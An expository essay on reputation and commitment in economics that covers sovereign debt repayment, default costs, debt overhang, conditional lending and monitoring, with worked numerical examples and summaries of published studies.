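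*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) suggests that observers can be less effective at deterring cheating when they remember more. In the paper's model, customers see how many times a seller has cheated in its last several sales, but not when. Suppose the seller cheats once in every 20 sales. A customer who sees one lapse in the last 20 puts the chance of being cheated this time at only 5 percent and buys anyway, so the seller can go on cheating at that rate. If customers saw only the last five sales, a seller that cheated once in every five would look like a 20 percent risk, which might be enough to drive them away. A longer record lets more customers see a lapse, but gives each of them less reason to act on it. The finding depends on customers not knowing the order of events, and on good work costing the seller less when customers trust it.

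### Why distrustful partners start small

Two parties that distrust each other can limit the damage by starting with little at stake. Someone who thinks a stranger has a one-in-ten chance of being honest would be foolish to risk 100 units on him, but might gladly risk 1 unit if a stranger who keeps his word could become a partner for years.

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is a good or bad type. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he found that under the most efficient arrangements the partners generally begin small and let the stakes grow, and that the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can start cooperating however pessimistic they are at first.

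Growth also gives a company more reason to keep its promise. The earlier company, with its gain of 60 and its loss of 10 a period, breaks its word at constant stakes because the bound is 45. If the gain and the loss both grow by 5 percent a period, the bound on today's gain rises to about 86, because most of what the company has to lose lies in future periods. The company then keeps its word for as long as it expects the growth to continue. Once the growth stops, the gain is again too large for the loss, and the company breaks its word when more is at stake than ever before. Observers who expect this have reason to withdraw their trust earlier.

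Stakes that rise to a known last round are even riskier, as an experiment shows. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had people play a two-stage game with a stranger, then move on to a new partner. In each stage, a player could take some tokens or give the partner three times as many. They studied how to divide ten tokens between the two stages.

When a computer split the tokens between stages at random, pairs earned most with about two-thirds of the tokens in the second stage. The best split was nearly the same when the players chose it themselves, and they moved towards it with experience. They also cooperated more at that split when they had chosen it than when the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues do not settle on a reason, but they ask whether people cooperate better once they recognise that a partner understands the game.

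Putting nearly all the stakes in the second stage does not help, because it makes good conduct in the first a less reliable sign of what will follow. With an even split, an opportunist who behaves well in the first stage gives up 5 for the chance to gain 15 by fooling the partner in the second. With a split of one and nine, the opportunist gives up 1 for the chance to gain 27. More opportunists will therefore pretend, and a betrayal will hurt the partner more. This was a short laboratory game for modest sums, with no time to build a longer record. But staged safety commitments also tend to put their lightest duties first and their heaviest last, so a clean record on the early steps is weaker evidence about the later ones than it looks.

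### When restraint fails

Hidden conduct is the most obvious danger because it makes breaches less likely to be noticed. The company in the first example will turn down a gain of 40 only if others notice at least 44 percent of breaches. The company also has some control over how likely they are to notice. If it means to cheat, each ten-percentage-point drop in that chance reduces its expected loss by 9, so it would pay up to that much for vaguer reports or stricter confidentiality.

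A short horizon can lead a company to break a promise even when everyone is watching closely. If the company expects to need its good name for only two more periods, it will turn down gains of up to about 8.6, down from 45. It may expect this because it is close to collapse, or because it is about to succeed so completely that it will no longer need anyone's trust.

A promise can also fail because the gain from breaking it grows larger than the loss, which entrenchment may cause. If the gain starts at 40 and rises by 10 percent each period, it reaches 48.4 after two periods. This is above the bound of 45 if the value of the company's reputation has stayed the same.

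Observers may be unable or unwilling to punish a breach. Customers who have built their business on a product hurt themselves by leaving. A lender that cuts off a defaulting government gives up profitable loans, and another lender may lend instead. Punishments that also hurt the punisher tend to be short. If observers forgive the company after three periods, the bound falls from 45 to about 12, and if the company is confident that they will overlook the breach, the bound falls to zero.

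A company also has less incentive to keep its promise when the public blames the whole industry for a breach. Suppose the public cannot tell five similar companies apart, and a breach by any one of them costs the industry 10 a period, spread evenly. The company that broke its promise loses only 2 a period, so its bound falls from 45 to 9, although the total damage is the same. Each company also suffers from breaches by the other four whether or not it keeps its own promise, and once the industry has a bad reputation, none of them has much left to protect.

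## Why do governments repay debts that no court can collect?

Economists can test these ideas in the market for sovereign debt, the money that governments owe. When a company fails to repay a loan, the bank can usually go to court and seize property. It is much less likely to manage this when the borrower is a foreign government, yet governments have borrowed abroad for centuries. Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, note that a great many of these governments paid far less than their contracts required in the 19th and 20th centuries. Even so, lenders on average got their money back and earned returns that compared well with those on their home governments' bonds.

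American and British law lets a government waive its immunity when it borrows abroad, so that creditors can sue it. But winning a lawsuit seldom brings in much money. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) judged that most developing countries' property abroad was negligible compared with what they owed. Bulow (2002) wanted the United States and Britain to repeal the provisions that allow these waivers and to leave a government's debts to its own courts as far as possible.

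### The threat of exclusion

In 1981 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz gave what became the standard answer, that governments repay because they fear losing access to foreign loans. A country's income rises and falls with harvests and export prices. Its government borrows in bad years so that people need not cut their spending as much, and repays in good ones. If it defaults, foreign lenders shut it out, and the country must get through every later bad year without loans.

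Fear of losing access to credit motivates a government to repay only up to a limit. Suppose access is worth 5 a year to a government from next year on, and its discount factor is 0.9. Permanent access is then worth 45 today, by the formula for keeping a promise. A government that owes 40 will repay, because default would save it 40 and cost it 45. If it owes 50, this fear alone will not make it repay. Lenders who understand this will stop lending before the debt reaches 45, even if the government would pay more interest for a larger loan. A country with a steadier income benefits less from access to credit, so its limit is lower.

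### Bulow and Rogoff's objection

*Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) argues that the threat of losing access to future loans cannot support any lending if a government that defaults can still save and insure itself abroad.

A hypothetical country has alternating good and bad harvests. Its government borrows 100 from foreign banks in each bad year and repays 110 in the next good year. One good year it refuses to pay, and the banks never lend to it again. It puts 100 of the unpaid 110 into a foreign account that also earns 10 percent, and spends the other 10. In the next bad year it withdraws 110 instead of borrowing 100, and in the following good year it deposits another 100 instead of repaying 110. It therefore has an extra 10 to spend every year, which is the interest on the 100 it kept, and never needs a loan.

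Real harvests are less regular, and lenders may forgive part of a debt after a disaster. Bulow and Rogoff therefore assume that the defaulter can also buy insurance abroad, paying in advance. In their general argument, the government stops paying when its debt reaches the highest level it will ever reach, and builds up savings instead. It aims to always hold savings equal to that peak minus what it would have owed under the old arrangement. Since the debt would never have exceeded its peak, the government never has to borrow. If the economy is growing, the peak has to be measured against the country's wealth. The government can spend what it used to spend, plus the interest on the peak debt.

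Lenders can foresee this, so they will not let the debt reach that peak. But under any lower limit the debt would still have a peak, and the government would stop repaying there too. The same argument rules out each lower limit in turn, until no lending is left. In the earlier example, access to loans was worth 5 a year only because the government had no other way to prepare for bad years.

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries "must be supported by the direct sanctions available to creditors". The key premise of their argument is that foreign banks and insurers will take a defaulter's money on normal terms and reliably pay it back. Since small countries do borrow, either sanctions support the lending or one of the argument's assumptions fails in practice.

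### Lenders who cheat a cheater

Kletzer and Wright (2000) reject the premise. In their model nobody, including lenders, can make a binding promise. A government that deposits 100 with a foreign bank becomes a lender itself, and no court can enforce its claim. When the harvest fails and the government asks for the 110 it is owed, the bank will pay only if it expects to gain at least that much from the relationship later. Otherwise it will keep the money, so the government has no safe way to save.

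The model also explains why a rival lender does not step in. Suppose a government defaults on lender A, and lender B then lends it 20 in return for 25 in the next good year. When that year comes, A offers to start lending again if the government pays it 15. Paying A 15 is cheaper than paying B 25, so the government accepts and B gets nothing. B expects this, so it does not lend. No lender has to make a sacrifice to punish anyone, because each "cheats a cheater" for its own profit.

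Kletzer and Wright also address a weakness in the original threat. A permanent ban on lending hurts the bank as well as the government, so after a default both would be better off dropping the ban and resuming their relationship. In their model, the lender instead stops providing money until the government makes a payment large enough to give the lender all the gains from resuming. The lender has no reason to soften this punishment, because no other arrangement would pay it more.

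On this account, many defaults are part of the bargain. The written contract sets the most the government will pay, in the best circumstances, and the parties negotiate a lower payment after a bad year. This fits the history that Kletzer and Wright cite, in which defaults seldom ended the relationship and almost always led to a settlement.

The assumption about lenders is harder to accept for ordinary deposits, because a government can sue a Swiss or American bank that holds its money, even if its own creditors have little hope of collecting from it. The assumption is more plausible for insurance, since a country may not find a foreign company willing and able to cover it against decades of failed harvests. Another practical problem with the defaulter's plan is that creditors can seize savings held abroad, at least if the government has waived its immunity and the law does not otherwise protect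 the account.

### Damage to other relationships

In their working paper *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) accept that a government can save abroad on normal terms after it defaults. They argue that default can still hurt the government because it makes people outside the debt market stop trusting it.

Cole and Kehoe give the example of Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 percent of exports, revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies and eventually nationalised one of them. More capital then left the country, even though lower debt payments reduced the government's need to raise money from investors. Cole and Kehoe think investors had concluded that García would not respect their property either. In 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies.

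In their model, a government deals with bankers and with workers, who work first and get paid afterwards. An oil company that drills a well and trusts the government not to raise its taxes later is in the same position as the workers. Everyone thinks there is a small chance that the government is honest and would hate to break any contract. If it breaks one, everyone learns that it is not honest, so the bankers stop lending and the workers stop working.

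Suppose the workers produce 150 a year, their pay is 90, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the government refuses to pay them, it keeps 150 now and gets nothing later. If it pays them this year and cheats them next year, it gets 60 now and 150 next year, which is worth 195 today, or 45 more than cheating them now. Waiting a second year adds 40.5 and a third adds about 36.5, for a total of 122. If the government also owes bankers 111, it would save that amount by defaulting but lose the workers' trust, so it will repay as long as it expects at least three more years of that trust.

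Cole and Kehoe show that adding a second group of bankers doubles both the government's gain from default and its loss, so the government behaves as before. To change its behavior, the other relationship must provide benefits that continue every year and that the government cannot replace with savings.

The result depends on people treating honesty as a single trait. Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that some kinds of doubt about a government would not spread from one relationship to another. Voters and local businesses may well believe that a government that refuses to pay foreign banks will still pay them, and some may even prefer that it not pay the banks. The Peruvian case doesn't show whether doubt spreads, because García broke his contracts with the oil companies at the same time as he limited debt payments, and investors could have reacted to the broken contracts alone.

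### Direct sanctions

Bulow and Rogoff's own explanation was that creditors can interfere with a defaulter's trade and financial dealings. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the two sides bargain repeatedly over how much the government will pay to avoid this interference. Kletzer and Wright compare these payments to protection money. Suppose creditors could block trade worth 20 a year to the country. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the government might pay about 10 a year, and at a discount factor of 0.9 those payments would support a debt of about 90.

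There is little historical evidence for such sanctions. Cole and Kehoe accept that creditors' governments sometimes used force or sanctions to collect debts in the 19th century, but find little sign of either in the 20th. Kletzer and Wright cite historical work by Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes, who found that lenders and their governments were markedly reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade. They also cite Jeffrey Sachs on the same reluctance towards Brazil, Ecuador and Peru in the 1980s. The threat of sanctions can deter default even if no one carries it out, but only if borrowers believe it, and a government that saw these defaulters go largely unpunished had little reason to.

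### How a record builds up and comes back

Two other models follow a borrower's reputation over time, as it grows with a good record or recovers after a default.

Douglas Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989) concerns borrowers in general, such as companies, and explains why a good repayment record becomes more valuable with age. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and others can choose between the two. Lenders cannot tell them apart at first. Suppose half of a group always repay, the other half have an 80 percent chance of repaying each year, and lenders drop anyone who defaults. To break even, lenders must charge new borrowers about 11 percent more than they would charge someone certain to repay. Most of the risky borrowers default within five years, so borrowers who have repaid for that long are mostly safe and pay about 5 percent extra.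 After ten years the extra charge is about 2 percent.

A borrower that can choose how much risk to take has little to lose at the start, when credit is expensive anyway, so it may gamble. If it survives, it gets cheap credit and becomes careful in order to keep it. Reputation therefore restrains new borrowers least, unless lenders think well of most of them from the start.

*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) applies a similar idea to governments, but lets a country rebuild its reputation after a default. The country's government switches between two types without lenders seeing it, as might happen after an election. One type always repays, while the other defaults when it suits its interests. The opportunistic type borrows exactly as the reliable type would and reveals itself only by defaulting, at an unpredictable time. The country's reputation then collapses. But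 a reliable government may take over, so each year without a default makes lenders more confident. They lend more and charge less interest until the country reaches the paper's "graduation date", after which further good conduct no longer improves its reputation.

In Amador and Phelan's model, lenders lend because the government may be the reliable type, and they charge more interest to cover the chance that it isn't. They don't need to agree on a boycott. Cole and Kehoe had found that a tiny doubt about a government's type supports almost no debt if only credit is at stake. In Amador and Phelan's model, the doubt never disappears because the government's type keeps changing.

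### What default has cost

Michael Tomz, a political scientist, examined three centuries of lending in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), using bond yields and what investors wrote at the time. He found that untested governments paid more to borrow than established ones and that the difference shrank as they repaid. Investors also considered the circumstances, thinking better of a government that had paid through a depression than of one that had paid only in easy years. He found little evidence that creditors relied on gunboats or trade sanctions. This is good evidence that lenders respond to a borrower's record, but it does not show that a defaulter loses more from their response than it saves by not repaying.

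Most studies before 2010 found that defaulters paid little extra to borrow afterwards and often borrowed again within two years. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that these studies got this result because they treated every missed payment alike, whether creditors lost almost everything or almost nothing. They calculated creditors' losses, known as haircuts, in all 180 restructurings of government debt with foreign banks and bondholders from 1970 to 2010. If a government replaces old bonds worth 100 with new ones worth 63, the haircut is 37 percent.

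The figures here come from the 2011 draft of their paper, which has the same average. Losses varied widely, and only half fell between 23 and 53 percent. Cruces and Trebesch also looked at what governments paid to borrow afterwards, using monthly bond data for 47 countries. A haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with interest rates 1.5 points higher in the first year after the restructuring and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. It was also associated with a 50 percent lower chance of the government returning to the market in any given year.

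These effects are large compared with earlier estimates, but the extra interest alone would not deter default. On a debt of $10 billion, the larger haircut saves a government $2.2 billion. Even if it had to borrow the whole $10 billion again and pay 1.5 points more for five years, the extra interest would come to $750 million. Some of that interest may not be punishment for the default, since countries that impose the largest losses may also be in the worst condition, and lenders would charge them more anyway. The comparison held after Cruces and Trebesch allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, but those adjustments don't capture changes in a single country's condition. A later model, Amador and Phelan's *Reputation and Partial Default* (2021), produces the same pattern of larger haircuts followed by higher interest rates.

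Creditors have long taken losses of this size. *Sovereign Haircuts* (2024), by Graf von Luckner, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, covers 327 restructurings since 1815 and combines the losses when a country restructured more than once before leaving default. The average loss was about 45 percent and changed little over two centuries.

The newest estimates cast doubt on whether default shuts governments out of private foreign credit. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) uses confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds through which 120 developing and emerging economies borrowed from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. Earlier studies mostly looked at total debt, which can fall even while a government is getting new loans, if it repays old ones faster. The records of individual loans show that about two-thirds of defaulters borrowed again from a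 private foreign creditor within a year, usually well before they had settled with the creditors they had defaulted on. The median wait was nine months, compared with three to seven years in earlier work.

Part of the difference comes from the definition, since a single small loan ends exclusion by this measure. Default still did lasting damage. More than half of a government's private foreign creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 percent on average and by about 90 percent in the fourth year, and it took more than a decade to recover fully. Bond investors stayed away for a long time, and governments came to rely on lenders that specialise in countries in trouble.

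The numbers from the first example roughly illustrate what this means for the theory. Access to credit is again worth 5 a year, starting next year, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| What default costs the government | Largest debt this supports |
|---|---|
| All access, for ever | 45 |
| All access for seven years | 23.5 |
| All access for three years | 12.2 |
| All access for one year | 4.5 |
| 53 percent of access for ten years | 15.5 |

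The last row assumes that a government that loses half of its credit also loses half of the benefit. This probably overstates the loss, because governments do their most urgent borrowing first. On these numbers, the slow loss of creditors supports more than three times as much debt as a full year of exclusion, but only about a third as much as the permanent ban in Eaton and Gersovitz's account. Using a standard model of sovereign debt, Graf von Luckner and Horn similarly find that exclusion as short as they measured cannot support the debts that governments actually have.

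Their results also count against part of Kletzer and Wright's account, in which other lenders keep away until a defaulter has settled with its first creditor. Most defaulting governments got new loans before settling, although the specialists who lent to them provided much less than the creditors who had left.

It is uncertain how much of the fall in credit is punishment. Interest rates rose only moderately after default, which Graf von Luckner and Horn attribute to governments borrowing less to keep rates down. A government in crisis may also borrow less for other reasons, such as spending cuts. The figures exclude lending by other governments and international institutions, which typically grows when private lending falls, so the total loss of credit is smaller than 53 percent.

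If creditors do leave in this way, a government that has just defaulted has fewer of them left to lose. In the model Graf von Luckner and Horn built to explain their data, this makes a second default more tempting soon after the first ends, whereas a government with many lenders and access to the bond market has more reason to keep paying.

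## Why does a heavily indebted borrower stop reforming, and what restores the incentive?

A government can fail its creditors without defaulting, by putting off reforms that would help it repay, such as collecting taxes more effectively or making it easier to start a business. These reforms hurt some voters immediately and take time to bring benefits, but they strengthen public finances. Cugat and Pizzinelli (2023), in *Market Reforms Can Stabilize Debt and Foster Growth in Developing Countries*, found that countries that enacted major reforms reduced their debt by an average of 3 percent of national output over several years. Their study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in crisis, attributes the fall to faster growth, higher tax revenue and cheaper borrowing.

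If a government owes too much, however, most of the gains from reform go to its creditors, so it has less reason to reform. Economists call this problem debt overhang.

### A reform that benefits only the creditors

Suppose a government has 60 available for repaying its debts and keeps whatever it doesn't have to pay. A reform would raise the 60 to 90, but the government would lose 10, in money or political support, by carrying it out.

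| Debt | Creditors get without reform | Government keeps without reform | Creditors get with reform | Government keeps with reform, after its cost | Does it reform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| 78 | 60 | 0 | 78 | 2 | Yes |
| 85 | 60 | 0 | 85 | −5 | No |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 90 | −10 | No |

At a debt of 50, the government keeps all 30 of the extra income from reform, so it carries out the reform. At 100, creditors take all the income whether or not the government reforms, so it would spend 10 on reform and get nothing back. The incentive disappears above 80, the debt at which the government would keep 10 of the extra income, just enough to cover the cost of reform.

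Creditors who are owed 100 can therefore gain by asking for less. If they cut the debt to 78, the government reforms and nets 2, and they receive 78 instead of 60. Krugman, in *Market-Based Debt Reduction Schemes*, describes a debt this large as being on the wrong side of the "debt relief Laffer curve", named after the idea that a lower tax rate can sometimes raise more revenue. Creditors don't gain by cutting a debt that is already below 80. If they cut it from 75 to 70, they lose 5, because the government would have reformed anyway.

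The example assumes creditors can take all the available income. Krugman (1988), in *Financing vs. Forgiving a Debt Overhang*, makes the same assumption and calls it an "enormous simplification". He takes as given the most a country can be induced to pay and sets aside the bargaining over that amount.

The history of defaults gives reason to doubt that creditors can take so much. Suppose they are owed 100 but can take only half of what the government has available. The government keeps 30 without the reform and 45 with it, or 35 after subtracting the reform's cost of 10, so it reforms despite the debt. On these numbers, overhang prevents reform only if creditors can take more than two-thirds of the extra income. The difficulty of collecting sovereign debts therefore helps preserve the borrower's incentive to reform.

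Some reforms may increase what creditors can take. If creditors can threaten a country's trade, reforms that expand trade give the country more to lose. Fafchamps (1996), in *Sovereign Debt, Structural Adjustment and Conditionality*, argues that a government may even reduce its exports to strengthen its position in debt renegotiations.

### How the incentive changes as debt grows

Over several years, reputation gives a government another reason to reform. If lenders see that it carries out its plans, they may charge it a lower interest rate. A one-percentage-point cut is worth more on a large debt than on a small one, but only if the government expects to pay the interest. The numbers in the table are invented.

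| Debt | Chance that the government pays in full | Rate cut for a good reform record | Expected saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| 100 | 90% | 2 points | 1.8 |
| 150 | 60% | 1 point | 0.9 |
| 200 | 30% | 0.5 points | 0.3 |

If reform costs 1.2 a year, it is worthwhile for the government at a debt of 100 but not at 150. At 150, the government will quite likely default, so it would never pay some of the interest that a good record would save. Lenders also offer a smaller discount because they know the government has less reason to keep promising reforms and carrying them out. The higher interest makes the debt grow faster, which weakens the incentive further.

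*Sovereign Debt and Structural Reforms* (Müller, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2019) also finds that reform effort falls once debt is high, but its explanation does not involve reputation. In the model, a country in recession borrows to keep up its spending and can make painful reforms that bring the recovery closer. The cost of defaulting varies randomly. When it is low enough to make a threat of default believable, creditors agree to reduce the debt.

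While debt is small, adding to it leads the government to put more effort into reform, because the recession hurts more. When debt is large, a recovery mainly makes creditors surer of being repaid. The value of their bonds rises, much of the gain leaves the country, and the government reforms less. Müller, Storesletten and Zilibotti's 2016 draft of *Sovereign Debt and Structural Reforms* explicitly excludes reputation, since its lenders cannot commit to punishing a government for past actions. Explanations with and without reputation therefore both predict that reform rises and then falls as debt grows, so finding that pattern in data would not show which is right.

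### Where the theories disagree

*Investment Cycles and Sovereign Debt Overhang* (Aguiar, Amador and Gopinath, 2009) studies foreign investment instead of reform. A government cannot credibly promise to keep taxes low once a foreign company has built its factory, and the more the government owes, the more it is tempted to raise them. Investors expect this, so they invest less as debt rises, and the problem is worse in recessions than in booms.

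Aguiar and colleagues agree with Krugman up to this point, but they conclude that debt relief never benefits both sides and cannot change the long-run level of investment. The government in their model is more impatient than the market, so if it starts again with less debt, it will borrow until it owes as much as before. They suggest that a balanced-budget rule could at least stop investment from suffering more in bad years than in good ones.

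The cut from 100 to 78, which leaves everyone better off, cannot happen in the model by Aguiar and colleagues. Krugman starts from a debt that the country has inherited and does not explain how it became so large. His account therefore fits best when something unexpected, such as a collapse in export prices, has pushed the debt above what any lender would knowingly have allowed. The account by Aguiar and colleagues fits better when the government's own habits produced the debt, in which case relief reduces it only temporarily.

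Diwan and Rodrik doubt that the loss of incentive matters much. They think the larger problem is that an indebted country cannot raise money for projects that would pay for themselves. Suppose the government in the first example, which owes 100, is willing to reform but has to borrow the 10 that the reform costs. After the reform, it has 90 to repay debts of 110. If all lenders share equally, the new lender gets back about 8.2 of its 10, while the old creditors get about 82 instead of 60. The new lender would lose about 1.8 to the old creditors, so it refuses to lend.

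On this view, the country needs new money more than debt forgiveness, and its existing creditors are the obvious source. Helpman, in *Voluntary Debt Reduction Incentives and Welfare*, shows that theory alone cannot settle whether investment should rise or fall with debt, because that depends on how freely capital can cross borders and on people's attitudes to risk.

### Paying for reform in instalments

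Conditionality means lending or forgiving debt only as the borrower carries out agreed reforms. Instead of cutting the debt, creditors could leave it at 100 and pay the government 12 for carrying out the reform. They would collect 90, leaving them 78 after the payment, and the government would net 2, the same as when the debt was cut to 78.

If the creditors pay the government 12 in advance for a reform that costs it 10, the government does better by keeping the money and skipping the reform. If they pay afterwards, it has to find the 10 first and trust them to pay. Paying in instalments reduces both risks. If the reform is split into four steps, each of which costs the government 2.5 and earns it 3, neither side can lose much by trusting the other for one more step.

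But a reform may produce nothing until the last step. A government that has passed three of the four tax laws it promised has received 9 in payments and brought its creditors no extra income. It can now ask for 15 for the fourth law, and the creditors will be tempted to agree because that law is worth 30 to them. It can also take the last payment and then stop enforcing the laws.

### Why lenders keep paying after a missed condition

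Instalments work only if the borrower believes that the lender will stop lending. Krugman's account of lending at a loss explains why the lender may continue. Suppose, ignoring ordinary interest, that a country owes 100 today and can pay only 20. Next year it will be able to pay either 100 or 40, with equal probability. Its creditors could lend it the missing 80 if it agrees to repay 100 next year. They would get back only 70 on average, so no new lender would make this loan.

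If the existing creditors refuse, however, the country falls into a disorderly default and they recover perhaps 50. If they lend, they collect 20 now and an average of 70 next year, or 90 in total. The loan by itself loses 10, but it leaves them 40 better off than refusing would.

Suppose the lenders had made the loan conditional on a reform, and the government did not carry it out. Their choice is still between 90 and 50, so they lend again. A government that can do the same calculation has little reason to fear that they will enforce the condition. Krugman therefore thought a threat to withhold the money would be hard to make credible.

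A lender's threat weakens as its stake in the borrower grows, and a rescue can increase that stake, as it did in Greece. Greek public debt was 180 percent of national output at the end of 2019, and European Union institutions held about 70 percent of it because of the bailouts (Philippopoulos and Economides, 2022). Those institutions had therefore lent Greece more than a year's output and would have suffered heavily from a default.

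A lender with many borrowers has a reason to be tougher because the others are watching, just as a chain store fights one rival to deter the next. In the Greek crisis, some people argued for this reason against any further concession, even if Greece had to leave the euro. *Pragmatism, the Greek crisis, and structural reforms* (Müller, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2015) disagreed. In their model, the best programme offers debt relief and regular support in exchange for austerity and reform, and improves the terms whenever the government can credibly threaten to walk out. A lender that commits to expelling the country instead does worse, because it sometimes has to carry out the threat, at great cost.

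In one simulation, the recession ended after six periods under this programme and after eight without it. The 2016 draft also finds that, for a country whose debt equals its annual output, the programme is worth more than cancelling the whole debt. This is a strong result against simply forgiving debt, but it comes from a model with chosen parameter values, not from observed programmes.

A weak point in the argument for flexibility is the model's assumption that chance determines how costly a default would be and that everyone can see the cost. Under that assumption, a government cannot get easier terms by making its threat to default more believable. A real government can do this to some extent, for instance by promising voters that it will reject the programme. The lender is also supposed to quit if the country simply fails to reform, but renegotiate if the country is ready to leave. A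 government that has missed a condition will naturally claim that it is ready to leave.

Fafchamps concludes that conditionality helps governments repay and can sometimes remove the overhang, especially if the lender also provides enough cheap credit. But it cannot achieve the best possible outcome. If private lenders expect conditionality, the borrower and the international institutions may fall into a trap in which the overhang persists, the parties reschedule the debt every few years, and the conditions never end.

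### Cutting the debt before or after the reform

Debt relief granted before a reform restores the borrower's incentive directly and requires no monitoring. Sachs (1989) argued in *Conditionality, Debt Relief, and the Developing Country Debt Crisis* that a government deep in debt has little reason to comply with loan conditions. He therefore expected forgiving debt to improve compliance more than postponing payments would, and possibly to increase what creditors received. He saw relief as a complement to loan conditions, not a replacement.

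Creditors often find it hard to agree on a cut. Suppose ten of them are each owed 10 of the 100. Without a deal each gets 6, and if all share the cut to 78, each gets 7.8. But a creditor who refuses still collects its full 10 once the government has reformed, as long as the others cut enough to make up for it. If four refuse, the other six get about 6.3 each and still gain a little. If five refuse, the other five would get only 5.6 each, less than without a deal, and the agreement collapses. Each creditor therefore has a reason to wait for the others to give way. Kobayashi, Nakajima and Takahashi (2022) describe this as a war of attrition among lenders, which delays relief while the debt continues to hold back the economy.

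Even a single creditor may refuse to cut the debt if it hopes for good luck. Suppose the government owes 160 and can repay 60, with a 30 percent chance of finding oil worth another 100. Reform would cost the government 10 and produce 30. At the current debt, the government would keep that 30 only if it found oil, and a 30 percent chance of keeping 30 is worth only 9, so it doesn't reform. The creditor then gets 60 without oil or 160 with it, an average of 90. To make reform worthwhile for the government, the creditor would have to cut the debt below about 88.6, which would then be the most it could collect. It therefore prefers to wait for the oil, even though reform would produce 20 more than it costs.

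Krugman proposes tying repayment to events the government cannot influence, such as oil prices or world interest rates. In this example, the government could owe 78 without oil and 178 with it. In either case it would keep 12 if it reformed and nothing if it did not, so it would reform, and the creditor would collect an average of 108.

Linking payments to exports or national output works less well, because the government's own effort raises both, so the creditor takes part of every improvement. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1988), in *LDC Debt*, agree, but think output-linked payments can still be useful when a government knows better than its lenders how willing it is to invest. Krugman concedes that no real contract can list every kind of good or bad luck; an oil-price formula, for example, gives a country no relief after a drought.

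Creditors who worry that a government will take debt relief and not reform may prefer to promise relief only after the reform. But that promise is time-inconsistent. Before the reform, the creditors would gladly accept 78. Once the government has carried it out, they could collect 90 and would rather break the promise. A government that expects this will not start reforming. A written contract helps if a court or another outsider can verify the reform, so relief after reform usually needs a monitor as well.

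### What a monitor can and cannot do

In the 2016 draft by Müller and colleagues, ordinary investors can see how hard a government is trying to reform, but this does not solve the problem because they cannot commit to acting on past neglect. An institution such as the IMF achieves more in the model because it can both observe the effort and commit to withdrawing. If it could not observe effort, its best contract would do no better than a market in which investors buy bonds linked to national output.

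Monitoring and enforcement are therefore each of limited use without the other. Monitoring is also harder in practice than in the model. An outsider can check whether a parliament has passed a tax law more easily than whether inspectors are collecting the tax. A government that earns its instalments by passing laws may put its effort into passing them rather than carrying them out.

### Does the evidence show overhang?

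The most direct evidence, which concerns reform itself, comes from *Structural Reforms in the Shadow of Debt Overhang* (Müller, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2024). In the paper's data, reform rises with debt up to a point, then falls as debt grows further. This fits the paper's model and counts against the idea that more debt always discourages reform. But a crisis can change a government's debt and its willingness to reform at the same time, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

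Older studies of investment disagreed. *Debt Overhang, Debt Reduction and Investment* (1990), an IMF study of the Philippines, found that foreign debt discouraged private investment, particularly after 1982. It estimated that cutting the debt by $1.3 billion, as a recent buyback had done, would raise investment demand by between half a percent and 2 percent of national output. This estimate is imprecise and covers only one country. *Debt overhang, liquidity constraints and adjustment incentives* found only weak evidence for overhang among heavily indebted countries, although their investment had also been weak since 1982. It concluded that new loans would probably do more for investment in the average debtor country than debt reduction. A country with large debts usually has trouble getting new credit too, so its low investment may result from either problem.

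A newer study with far more data, *Explaining Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Debt Overhang Thresholds* (Bhattacharya, Goumilevski and colleagues, 2026), estimates the level at which further debt starts to slow growth in each of 105 countries, using figures from 1980 to 2022. The study allowed this level to change over time, but it moved little within each country. It ranged across countries from about 20 percent of national output to almost 210 percent, with an average of 67 percent.

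A lender therefore cannot use a single debt figure to judge when overhang begins. Countries with better institutions could carry more debt, and in some groups of countries so could those with a better record of payment. Countries could carry less debt where foreigners held more of it. Overhang would explain that, since the gains from growth leave the country, but so would the risk that foreign lenders suddenly withdraw. Slower growth also doesn't necessarily mean less reform, since an economy may stagnate even when its government reforms energetically.

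Greece may be such a case. The Centre for European Reform noted in *Taking stock* (November 2014) that Greece was among the busiest reformers in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, although its debt had reached 176 percent of output. In the simple example, a government so deep in debt would do nothing. But Greece was reforming under bailout conditions, and its reforms concentrated on tax collection, public-sector cuts and privatisation, which its lenders had most reason to want. Müller and colleagues, writing six months later, thought that Greek politics had failed to deliver major reforms. Both judgements could be right if Greece did much of what its lenders asked but less of what would have restored growth.

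The wider record of conditional lending is poor. Sachs warned in the 1980s that the IMF and the World Bank relied too much on detailed conditions, because enforcement of those conditions was "rather weak". *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly, 2004) later examined the twenty countries that received the most adjustment loans (loans made in return for promised reforms) from the two institutions between 1980 and 1999. None achieved reasonable growth while keeping all its main policy distortions under control.

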